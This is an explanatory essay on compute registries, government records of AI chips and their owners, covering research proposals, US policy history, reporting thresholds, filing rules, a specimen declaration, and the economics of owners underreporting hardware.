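# Compute registries: requiring owners to declare AI hardware to a government, and checking that they tell the truth

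## What a compute registry is and how far governments have gone

A compute registry is a government record of AI hardware, its owners and its locations. It is compiled from declarations, which are reports that owners must file on the hardware they hold. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such registries since at least 2023, mostly as groundwork for other rules. A government needs to know who has the chips before it can license or inspect large AI projects or control where chips go. States and companies already keep similar registers of cars, shares and nuclear material. Like those registers, a compute registry relies on information from people who may gain by misreporting it.

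### Why regulators look at chips

An AI chip is a processor designed for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. AI chips grew out of the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip for drawing images on a screen. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) date the modern era of AI to about 2010 to 2012, when researchers first trained AI systems on GPUs and could make the systems much larger. Training means running large amounts of data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Developers do this in data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers with the power and cooling to run them.

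A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so a count of FLOP measures how much work a training run took. FLOP/s measures how many operations a machine can perform each second. An H100 chip manages roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the number formats common in training. Several recent US bills set their threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 FLOP of training. One H100 at full speed would need about 3,000 years to reach that threshold, while 12,000 of them would need about 96 days. Real training runs take longer because they reach only part of a chip's top speed. Training a leading model within a useful time therefore requires thousands of chips at once.

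The chips must also exchange results constantly as they work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes training runs in which hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, linked by fast connections, compute for weeks or months. Shavit says this leaves a large physical and logistical footprint. It is also expensive. An article in the magazine Asterisk, written when the H100 and its predecessor were the usual equipment, put the price of a chip at $10,000 to $40,000. At those prices, 12,000 chips cost between $120 million and $480 million, not including the building.

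AI hardware is far easier to track than datasets, algorithms or trained models, which anyone who has them can copy almost for free without others noticing. Advanced AI chips such as the H100 must be manufactured, and according to Asterisk, fewer than two dozen facilities in the world can make them. Asterisk also reports that manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove.

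Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring and reporting it do seem easy. Verification is easy for a chip that an inspector can examine, but much harder for one that nobody has reported.

Counting chips has a second limit, even when owners are honest. Shavit points out that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and at most the code and data differ. A registry can therefore show who is able to train a large model, but not what anyone has trained.

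A compute registry also does not cover every machine that could do the calculations for training AI. Asterisk roughly estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on laptops would take about 10,000 of them for a month. The laptops would cost $24 million to buy, while the original training run probably cost $4 million to $12 million. Training on laptops would not work with present methods anyway. This is a reasonable argument for leaving ordinary computers off the register, though it depends on how people train models today.

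### What goes on the register

The most complete kind of registry tracks individual chips. As Asterisk describes it, the registry lists each chip's unique number and owner, records every change of ownership, and keeps damaged and retired chips on record. A regulator would also want to know each chip's location.

Suppose a manufacturer finishes a chip and enters its serial number in the registry. A cloud company buys the chip and declares its number and the address of the data center that houses it. Some years later, the company sells the chip to a university. The company reports the sale, the university declares the chip, and the entry changes to the university's name and address. When the chip fails, the university reports that it has scrapped it. At every point, one owner is responsible for the chip. If the company reports a sale but no buyer declares the chip, the regulator knows which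 company to ask about which chip.

A simpler registry would record only the number of chips of each type at each site. This would be less work for owners to file, but the regulator would find it harder to check because it could not follow a single chip from one owner's declaration to the next.

Totals also need a common unit, since chips differ greatly in speed. The H100-equivalent expresses any mix of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. An owner with 8,000 H100s and 8,000 chips that run half as fast has 12,000 H100-equivalents.

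An owner must file a declaration if its holding on that scale is above the reporting threshold. Above the regulatory threshold, stricter rules apply, such as licensing or inspection. Underreporting means declaring less hardware than one holds, or filing nothing when a declaration is due. For example, if stricter rules begin at 10,000 H100-equivalents, an owner with 12,000 could file a plausible declaration of 9,999 to avoid them.

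Compute registries differ from several related schemes that sometimes have similar names. A model registry lists trained AI systems or their developers. Shavit mentions a similar software registry, which China's internet regulator set up for recommender algorithms. A data center registry lists buildings, and a building can stay the same for years while its owner replaces all the chips inside. Customer checks by cloud providers, often called "know your customer" after the banking term, identify who rents computing power, which may not be who owns the hardware.

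### How researchers arrived at the idea

People who have proposed registries agree on the basic record but disagree about whose chips should be in it. Much of the disagreement arises because they are trying to solve different problems.

Shavit proposed a way for a government to check that nobody had trained a model in breach of agreed rules. His scheme has three parts. First, software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Second, the owner would keep records of each training run, detailed enough for inspectors to confirm that the run would have produced the snapshots they found on a random sample of the owner's chips. The third part is an early form of registry, in which countries that produce chips would monitor the supply chain to account for every chip, so that nobody could secretly acquire more and then "underclaim their total to hide from inspectors".

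The first two parts depend on the third. Inspectors draw their random sample from declared chips, so they can never select an undeclared one, however large the sample. Shavit assumes an opponent who will break the rules only if he can still appear compliant, and such an opponent would do the forbidden work on undeclared chips. Shavit acknowledges that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, before any scheme began, and that governments might not be able to locate them. Those chips, together with less specialized hardware, limit how small a training run his system could reliably detect.

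The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the ban, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), therefore recommended that the bureau pilot a registry of exported chips. Owners would report whenever they resold, destroyed or lost a chip, and the bureau would call in chips at random for inspection.

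The CNAS proposal would require only a license that the bureau would normally grant, with a reporting duty modeled on existing requirements for some high-performance computers. CNAS thought a pilot might cost under $1 million, mostly in one-time setup costs, if the bureau used its existing inspection capacity. But the registry would cover only exports, so an American company with 12,000 chips in Ohio would not appear in it.

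Sastry and colleagues extended the idea to an international AI chip registry, one of four ways they list to improve what governments can see of AI development. The other three are making estimates from public information, requiring cloud providers and developers to report training, and monitoring workloads with methods that protect privacy. The nineteen authors say they differ considerably on which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, and they warn about threats to privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and concentration of power. A registry would be worth stealing because it would show who holds the world's AI chips and where.

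In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis examined what a US registry would require. Manufacturers would first have to register the chips they make. This looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could deal with two or three companies. Getting owners to report every later transfer looked much harder. American law already requires American organizations to report transfers of certain military goods, but the group found no precedent for requiring foreign organizations to report sales between themselves. The US government would have to extend its rules on foreign products that rely on American technology, and threaten to cut off those who refused from American supply chains. The group expected allies to object.

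According to that analysis, most of the other companies that design AI chips keep them and sell access through the cloud. A registry based only on sales would miss these chips, so the duty to register has to begin when a chip leaves the factory or when someone takes possession of it.

Convergence Analysis also predicted that a globally enforced registry would immediately reduce chip smuggling. This has not been tested, and the group doubted that the bureau had enough money to enforce the policy. More plausibly, it predicted that registration, which restricts nobody by itself, would make it easier to introduce later restrictions, such as a cap on an organization's computing power. Both supporters and opponents of a registry can cite this prediction in their favor.

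Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the most demanding case, an agreement between rival states that expect each other to cheat. They would first establish where the chips are, through self-reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then monitor the chips with security cameras or location verification. Location verification usually checks where a chip is by timing its replies to servers at known places. They would track chips rather than search for secret data centers because covert sites may be hard to find, the chip supply chain is narrow, and advances in distributed training will let many separate data centers act as one. A register limited to the largest data centers would not cover a group of sites with 5,000 chips each, even if they could train a model together.

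### What governments have done

The nearest precedent is a short-lived American requirement. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which, among other things, directed the Commerce Department to make organizations with large computing clusters report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the threshold for a large cluster as more than 10^20 operations per second, with networking at 100 gigabits per second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s, so the hypothetical owner with 12,000 would have had nothing to report.

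These three facts about a cluster are the core of a declaration. The order would have given the government a list of the largest clusters in the country, but not the full registry that Asterisk describes, because a total for each cluster doesn't identify individual chips or track them when they are sold.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make such reporting a standing requirement, after a pilot survey earlier that year. According to its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the rule would cover developers of the most powerful models and of computing clusters. The bureau planned to add the requirement to its regulations on industrial base surveys, which it uses to gather information about industries that matter for defense. Most of the detail in the announcement was about models,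 specifically their development, cybersecurity, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

On December 19, 2024, five senators introduced a bill to make a related duty law, but it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) used the same measure of size, 10^20 operations per second, and would have set up an office in the Commerce Department with procedures for data centers of that capacity to report their facilities. Sellers of advanced chips would have had to record each foreign customer's name, its ultimate owners and where the chips would be used. A regulator would want to compare the data centers' reports with the sellers' records, but those records would have covered only foreign buyers.

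President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the instruction that had led to the proposed rule. Ansari argues that the order is still an important precedent because it showed that governments can administer such reporting requirements. That seems generous, since the policy lasted fifteen months and produced only a pilot survey and a draft rule. Ansari also makes a more important caveat, that nobody has tested how accurate or complete the reports would be when the people filing them want to deceive.

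By December 2026 Congress had moved on to broader bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe apply to models and the companies that develop them. So do the safety frameworks and incident reports that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors announced in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

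The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July 2026, called for a register of AI developers, which can differ greatly from a register of hardware. It defined a "large frontier developer" as a company that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had also passed certain levels of revenue and AI spending. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that these developers would register with an official in the Commerce Department. A company that owned a million chips and rented all of them to others would not meet the definition, because it had trained nothing.

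One clause of the SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering hardware. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include chips. If the center limited chips, it would need a way to count how many each company had.

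The Commerce Department has been regulating the chips themselves through export controls. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports on a rule that the department announced on November 16, 2026. The rule restricts supplies of AI chips to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and requires new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers must all investigate who owns or controls their customers. These licensing duties and customer checks may produce useful records of who bought which chips, but such records fall short of an up-to-date register of who holds them.

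The lack of such a record has already come up in Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, at a hearing in early December Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang, until recently the head of Nvidia, on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to a single customer, Megaspeed. A chip-level registry with current locations would have given Warren a record to compare with his answer.

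The EU's AI Act also approaches computing power through models, placing extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold measures the work done in training, so it reveals little about how much hardware anyone owns. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers. Ansari surveyed these two approaches and the revoked American order in April 2026 and found that all three relied on figures that companies reported about themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed every relevant training run.

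### Correct and complete

A hardware register can be incorrect or incomplete, and these are separate failings. It is correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if it lists everything it should. For example, if a data center holds three chips, a register of its contents that accurately lists only two of them is correct but incomplete, while one that accurately lists all three plus a fourth that doesn't exist is complete but incorrect.

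| Chip number | In the data center | Register A | Register B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | Yes | Listed | Listed |
| 0002 | Yes | Listed | Listed |
| 0003 | Yes | Listed | Missing |
| 0004 | No | Listed | Missing |

Register A lists all three chips and a fourth that is not there, so it is complete but incorrect. Register B is correct but incomplete, because both of its entries are true but it leaves out chip 0003.

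An inspector can find the error in Register A by asking to see each chip on the list, because the owner cannot produce chip 0004. The same method fails on Register B, because the owner can show her both listed chips, 0001 and 0002. To find the unlisted chip, 0003, she has to start with the racks or a seller's delivery records and check them against the list.

Registry proposals rely on these properties to different degrees. CNAS is concerned about registered chips being moved somewhere they should not be, so random requests to produce chips suit its purpose well. An owner who wants to stay under a regulatory threshold creates the opposite problem, which is chips that were never registered. The 9,999 H100-equivalents on the invented owner's declaration can all be real, at the stated address and in working order. An inspector could check every entry, find no errors, and still not discover the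 2,001 that the owner left out.

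## Deciding what must be declared, by whom and when

The hypothetical owner who left 2,001 chips out of its declaration committed an offense only if the rules required it to list them. A loosely written rule might have let it omit chips that belonged to a subsidiary, were waiting in a warehouse or came from an older generation. Before a regulator can call a declaration false, it has to decide which chips count, how to add them up, who must file and how quickly.

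### Which chips count

The quickest way to decide which chips must be declared is to borrow an existing definition. Scher and Thiergart use the one in US export controls, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centers. It excludes most gaming graphics cards and most general-purpose processors. But the definition needs regular updates. The US government had to revise the first version, partly because chips and the ways developers use them kept changing.

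Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a broader approach in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a ban on large training runs, enforced partly through a register of chips. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they would count any that could be set up to train or run AI, once their combined speed passes a limit. This avoids the gaps that a list of chip models would leave, but an owner can't tell from a product label whether the rule applies.

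A published list of chip models seems more practical for a national registry, with a catch-all for unlisted chips above a stated speed. An owner could look up each model it holds, and the regulator could add new models as they go on sale.

A compute registry would mostly exclude consumer graphics cards. Scher and Thiergart warn that people might pool gaming cards for a large training run, as cryptocurrency miners have. But they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice a large pool, and they worry about privacy if governments monitor consumer hardware. A reasonable compromise is to exempt cards in ordinary use but count them when an organization installs them in bulk in a data center.

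Older chips are a harder case. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. So an old chip becomes more useful over time for reaching any fixed level of capability. But the improvements also help the owners with the most hardware, who may still produce the most capable models of the day.

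Whether a registry should keep listing old chips depends on what it is for. A government that wants to know who could build the leading models can drop chips from the list as they fall behind, but one worried about a danger that remains as the leading models advance, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon, should keep old chips on the list.

### The unit

Most proposals measure hardware by its speed, but a chip has several speeds. The H100 can work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the 8-bit format is faster but less precise. It also has a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some calculations when enough of the numbers are zeros in the right pattern. Engineers call the speed without this shortcut "dense".

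NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers, both with an asterisk. According to the matching footnote in a datasheet with earlier, rounded figures (NVIDIA, 2024), the marked speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it. The dense 16-bit speed is therefore about 989 trillion operations per second.

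Dividing Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^20 operations per second by each speed gives very different counts of chips.

| Speed used for the H100 | Operations per second | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 trillion | about 101,000 |
| 16-bit with sparsity, or 8-bit dense | 1,979 trillion | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | about 25,300 |

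An owner with 30,000 H100s would have to report only under the last row. A threshold in operations per second therefore needs to specify the number format and whether sparsity counts.

Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. They also express it as total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. For the H100, this is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Using the 8-bit speed instead gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the choice of format hardly changes the result.

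The exact version of a chip matters too, because a declaration of "12,000 H100s" would not tell the regulator whether the stricter rules apply. NVIDIA's figures put the H100 NVL at about 84 percent of the speed of the fastest version, the SXM, so 12,000 NVLs would be about 10,130 H100-equivalents. The rounded figures in the older datasheet put the PCIe version at 80 percent, so 12,000 of those would be 9,600 H100-equivalents, which is below the invented regulatory threshold of 10,000.

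Memory also limits training, because the AI model has to fit in it. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed but still include it. Their limit applies to any group of chips with more speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is what 16 H100s have combined. Fourteen NVL chips, with 94 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit even though their speed is only about 12 H100-equivalents. A simple registry could base its threshold on speed alone and ask owners for the exact chip model, which the regulator can use to look up the memory.

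### Where to set the reporting threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only three set a limit on hardware speed: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table below converts their limits into H100-equivalents at the dense 16-bit speed. It also includes the threshold from the American executive order and a threshold based on power use that Scher and Thiergart suggest for data centers. The prices assume about $31,000 per chip, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

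| Threshold | Source | H100-equivalents | Price of the hardware | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Scher and colleagues | 16 | $500,000 | Monitoring |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues | 101 | $3.2 million | Licensing |
| 1 megawatt | Scher and Thiergart | about 1,000 | $31 million | Registration of the data center |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre | 1,011 | $32 million | Licensing |
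| 10^19 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues | 10,111 | $316 million | Prohibition |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre | 101,112 | $3.2 billion | Prohibition |
| 10^20 FLOP/s, with fast networking | Executive Order 14110 | 101,112 | $3.2 billion | Reporting |

The lowest threshold would cover any organization with three standard eight-chip servers in one building, including many university laboratories and small companies. Scher and colleagues chose it to fit the limits on training in their proposed treaty. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where the treaty would require approval, and two years to reach 10^24, where it would ban training. They note that very few individuals own that much hardware. They also expect the limit to be hard to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

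The number of sites falls quickly as the threshold rises. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Only 335 to 1,325 use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The number using more than 1 megawatt must be between 1,325 and 30,000, which is a wide range when budgeting for a registry. The 10-megawatt figure probably leaves out some company-run and Chinese sites. But most data centers have no AI chips to declare. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart put AI's share of data center power use at less than 20 percent.

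The main weakness of a threshold based on power is that it would require filings from thousands of sites that do no AI work. A fixed threshold would also correspond to more computing over time, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, on the estimate that Scher and Thiergart use. After three years at that rate, one megawatt could power about four times as many H100-equivalents. The conversion from power to chips is also rough. Scher and Thiergart equate 1 megawatt with about 1,000 H100s, but their own figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s implies about 770 per megawatt.

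One advantage of a threshold based on power is that it covers buildings without AI chips that an owner could later convert to house them. To track these buildings, a regulator could keep a short list of large data centers, separate from the register of chips.

Most of the thresholds in the table are regulatory. The reporting threshold should be well below the regulatory one. Suppose both were 10,000 H100-equivalents. An owner who claimed to have 9,999 would have no duty to file anything, and the regulator might never learn that the owner existed. With a reporting threshold of 1,000, the same owner would have to list its chips and keep the list current.

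A reporting threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents seems a reasonable starting point for the invented registry. Hardware on that scale costs about $31 million, so its owners will have accountants and purchase records. Most university clusters would be exempt. The regulator could also ask less of smaller owners, for example by accepting totals from those with under 5,000 H100-equivalents and requiring serial numbers above that, but totals would be harder to check.

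Someone has to be able to change the threshold without waiting for a new law. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the limit on cluster size immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. A national regulator could have a similar power, with parliament or Congress approving the changes.

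### Who files

Suppose a company owns 12,000 chips, keeps them in a building run by a second company and rents them to a third. A registry could plausibly require any of the three to file. The proposed American rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have covered companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. The owner and the building's operator might both say they possess the cluster, or each might say the other does. Scher and Thiergart's description of a registry also leaves open who must file, since it places the duty on chip owners or data center operators.

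The simplest rule is to make the owner responsible for declaring the hardware. The owner has the purchase records and decides whether to sell, and hardware changes owners less often than it changes customers. The building's operator can file a shorter notice listing the owners of the equipment it houses, for the regulator to compare with the owners' declarations.

Leasing complicates a rule that owners must file, because the legal owner may be a bank or leasing company that has never seen the chips. A workable rule would require a lessee with exclusive use of the hardware for a long period, such as a year, to file and to name the legal owner in the entry. Ordinary cloud customers, who may rent a few chips for an afternoon, would file nothing. But a customer who reserves most of a cluster for months has much of the power that the registry is meant to reveal, so the owner's entry should name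 any customer with exclusive use of more hardware than the reporting threshold.

Cloud computing also reduces the number of owners who need to file. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent remotely instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centers that governments can track. This would make a registry easier to run, but it would also make universities and small firms dependent on a handful of cloud companies, which is a major drawback if the policy has no other benefit.

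Government and military hardware needs separate treatment. Scher and Thiergart point out that a duty to report every medium or large data center could expose sites that run classified networks, and they advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities. A national registry can keep classified holdings in a separate file that only cleared officials can read, and still include them in the national total. In a precedent from arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union used a classified agreement to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of weapons declared under START I, their 1991 treaty limiting nuclear weapons.

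Leaving military chips out altogether would be worse. Anyone comparing the register with production figures would find a large gap, and could not tell how much of it came from military hardware and how much from false declarations. A private contractor could also claim an exemption for chips it uses mostly for commercial work.

### Adding up holdings under common control

A threshold means little until the rules define which hardware to add together. The American order counted each cluster separately, and a cluster had to be networked at 100 gigabits per second. The proposed rule kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the required networking speed to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A company with two sites of 60,000 H100s each, joined only by a slow link, would have had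 nothing to report, because each site alone was below the threshold.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would count chips together if they are in the same place, linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or networked by their owners to work together. It would also forbid governments to split up, hide or reassign chips to stay under the limit. But the three conditions depend on how the chips are arranged, so if an owner split 12,000 chips equally among three distant, unconnected buildings, the treaty would treat them as three clusters. Each would be far above the treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so the split does no harm there. If the threshold were 10,000, none of the three clusters would reach it.

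Separate sites may also be able to train a model together, as Scher and Thiergart expect. If spreading 100,000 chips over 20 sites made training 30 percent more expensive, they think a state that wanted to break an agreement would pay the extra. A registry meant to show who could train a large model should therefore add up all the AI hardware each owner controls, across all sites.

For a national registry, the rules could be these:

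- All companies with the same ultimate controller count as one owner. The controller, or "beneficial owner", is whoever can direct the companies in practice, through shares, voting rights or a contract.
- Chips in a joint venture count in full toward the total of every parent that can direct their use, but only once toward the national total.
- Chips that separate owners run together as one system count as a single holding, and one of the owners files for all of them.
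- An owner's total for each quarter is the most it held on any day, so a sale just before the filing date doesn't lower it.

Each parent counts all of a joint venture's chips because dividing them by share of ownership could hide a large venture. Ten companies that each owned a tenth of a 12,000-chip venture would then report 1,200 each, and none would appear to be above 10,000. Counting in full may seem harsh on companies that own only half of a venture, and dividing the chips would be fairer in accounting terms.

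American controls on radioactive material show how a buyer can avoid stricter rules by splitting a purchase if nobody adds up the parts. The controls sort material into categories by danger, and are stricter for category 2 and above than for the smaller quantities in category 3. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested whether a fake buyer could get material suitable for a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive contamination. In *Nuclear Security* (July 2016), the GAO reported that it set up three fictitious companies, obtained a license for one, and then got sellers to commit to supplying category 3 quantities that together made up a category 2 quantity.

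The GAO tested the controls again for *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, published in July 2022. Its investigators used forged licenses to buy category 3 quantities from two sellers, and the GAO warned that a buyer could combine such purchases to reach category 2.

The GAO tested licenses to buy, whereas a registry records what people already own. A registry has the same weakness if each seller or site checks only its own share and no one keeps a running total for the buyer. The registry can keep that total, but only for registered hardware. Owners can combine small or older unregistered holdings, which weakens any threshold.

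### What an entry contains and when it changes

The American order asked for location and total computing power. Scher and colleagues propose a register that would also list the type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and how the chips are connected.

The serial numbers make the biggest difference. If the registry records only totals, an owner can sell 500 chips and buy 500 others without changing their entry. Serial numbers reveal the swap, and also show if two owners claim the same chip. Ansari compares this tracking to how governments account for nuclear material.

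But serial numbers can be faked. Scher and Thiergart say ordinary ones would not withstand a determined opponent, and suggest identifying each chip by a secret key stored inside it. The chip could then prove its identity by answering a challenge that requires the key. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but it is unclear how well they would resist an attacker with physical access. A registry can start with printed serial numbers and start checking keys later.

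Each entry also needs a status for every chip, such as running, stored, in transit or broken. Without one, an owner could excuse a low count by saying that it left out chips not in use. Scher and colleagues would treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. An owner could repair a broken chip or sell it to someone who will. For an ordinary national registry, a certificate from an approved recycler would probably be enough.

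Chips in transit can drop out of both the seller's and the buyer's totals. To prevent this, the seller should remain responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms that they have arrived. If the seller ships 800 chips and the buyer confirms only 750, the missing 50 stay on the seller's entry.

Proposals combine regular updates with reports of particular events. Under the draft treaty, each government would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chips moved. The technical body would have to approve each move, and inspectors could watch. Those rules suit an agreement between rivals, but in a national registry, requiring approval for every sale would amount to licensing, so notice alone seems more proportionate. Owners could be required to report sales, moves between sites, losses, thefts and scrapping within a week, and to file a full statement every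 quarter.

The proposed American rule would have required quarterly reports that also covered plans for the following six months, giving the government early notice of new clusters. But if quarterly reports were the only filings, an owner that bought 5,000 chips early in a quarter could hold them for almost three months before they appeared on the register.

Under the rule, a company that had filed at least once and then fell below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had made seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, which would take almost two years. This is useful because an owner that had declared 12,000 chips could not leave the register immediately by claiming to have sold most of them. A government running a national registry could also ask where the chips went.

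### The first declaration

New chips are easier to register than those already in use, because a registry can record them before they leave the factory. Each later owner then takes over an existing record. Governments could also require new chips to include location verification, as *The Closing Window* recommends. But new hardware takes more than a year to become a large share of the total, so a registry that covered only new chips would miss most of the world's computing power at first.

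Existing chips have no such record. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, which is encouraging because researchers outside government cannot demand sales records. But it had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the chips.

The first declaration therefore depends heavily on what owners say. It works like the opening balance in a set of accounts, because each later declaration must equal the previous one plus chips received and minus chips disposed of. If the invented owner first declares 9,999 chips and then buys 400, its next declaration will correctly show an increase of 400. Even if it reports every change accurately for years, each total will still be 2,001 chips too low.

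The first declaration should ask for more than later ones, to make it harder for owners to start with a false total. The regulator could require an owner to list every AI chip it has acquired since a fixed date, such as January 2022, with the seller, the date and what has happened to the chip since. It could then check the total by comparing this history with sales records. This means more work for owners, and some will have lost the paperwork for older chips or bought them second-hand. The form needs to let them say so, since otherwise honest owners will either guess or leave those chips out.

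Timing involves a similar compromise. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find and list all their clusters. They also discuss staging the declarations, with data centers of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would let inspectors begin with the sites that matter most and are easiest to find, but it would give owners of smaller sites more time to hide chips.

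A government can limit that problem by setting a single date on which ownership counts, no later than the day it announces the rules, and staggering only the filing deadlines. A small owner might have four months to fill in the form, but it would have to declare what it held on the set date and account for any hardware it no longer had. *The Closing Window* gives a reason not to wait too long before starting. The more widely companies distribute chips among small buyers, the harder it becomes to bring those chips together later.

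### A specimen entry

The invented owner should file the entry below for an ordinary quarter after its first declaration, assuming a reporting threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents and the rules described above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner filing | Example Compute Inc. |
| Ultimate controller | Example Holdings Inc., which owns all its shares |
| Other companies included | Example Research LLC, under the same controller |
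| Period | January to March 2027 |
| Chip model | Nvidia H100 SXM, 80 GB; each counts as 1 H100-equivalent |
| Site A | 8,400 running; Example Compute's own building in Columbus, Ohio |
| Site B | 3,200 running; owned by Example Research, in rented space in Dayton, Ohio |
| In transit | 240, moving from Site A to Site B |
| Broken | 160, stored at Site A, with no certificate of destruction |
| Total at end of period | 12,000 |
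| Highest total on any day | 12,000 |
| Change since last filing | 11,600 held before, plus 400 received, minus 0 disposed of |
| Total speed | 1.19 × 10^19 FLOP/s, dense 16-bit |
| Networking | 400 gigabits per second within each site; no fast link between sites |
| Large customers | None with exclusive use of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents |
| Plans for the next six months | No purchases or sales |
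| Serial numbers | Attached list of 12,000, with the site and status of each chip |

The owner has 12,000 H100-equivalents, which is above the regulatory threshold of 10,000, so the stricter rules apply. They would still apply if broken chips and chips in transit were excluded, because 11,600 would remain. But if Example Research could file separately, Example Compute's own total would be 8,800 and neither company would reach 10,000. To declare 9,999 under the current rules, the owner would have to leave 2,001 serial numbers off the list and change the totals to match.

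## Why owners underreport when a declaration brings stricter rules

The hypothetical owner can declare all 12,000 H100-equivalents and accept the stricter rules, or declare 9,999 and avoid them. Economists have modeled choices like this since the 1960s, mostly for crime and taxes. Their model can be worked through by hand, and a regulator can use it to see which owners are likely to lie and what would persuade them to report honestly.

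### The owner's calculation

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker described an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offense against the chance and severity of punishment. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this idea to tax returns in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In their model, a taxpayer chooses how much income to declare, knowing that officials may investigate and charge a penalty on any undeclared income.

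For a chip owner, the choice depends on four quantities:

- C is what the stricter rules would cost the owner, including fees, inspections and delays.
- p is the detection probability, the chance that a false declaration is found out.
- F is the penalty if that happens.
- k is the cost of concealment, such as keeping a second set of records. The owner pays this whether or not anyone finds out.

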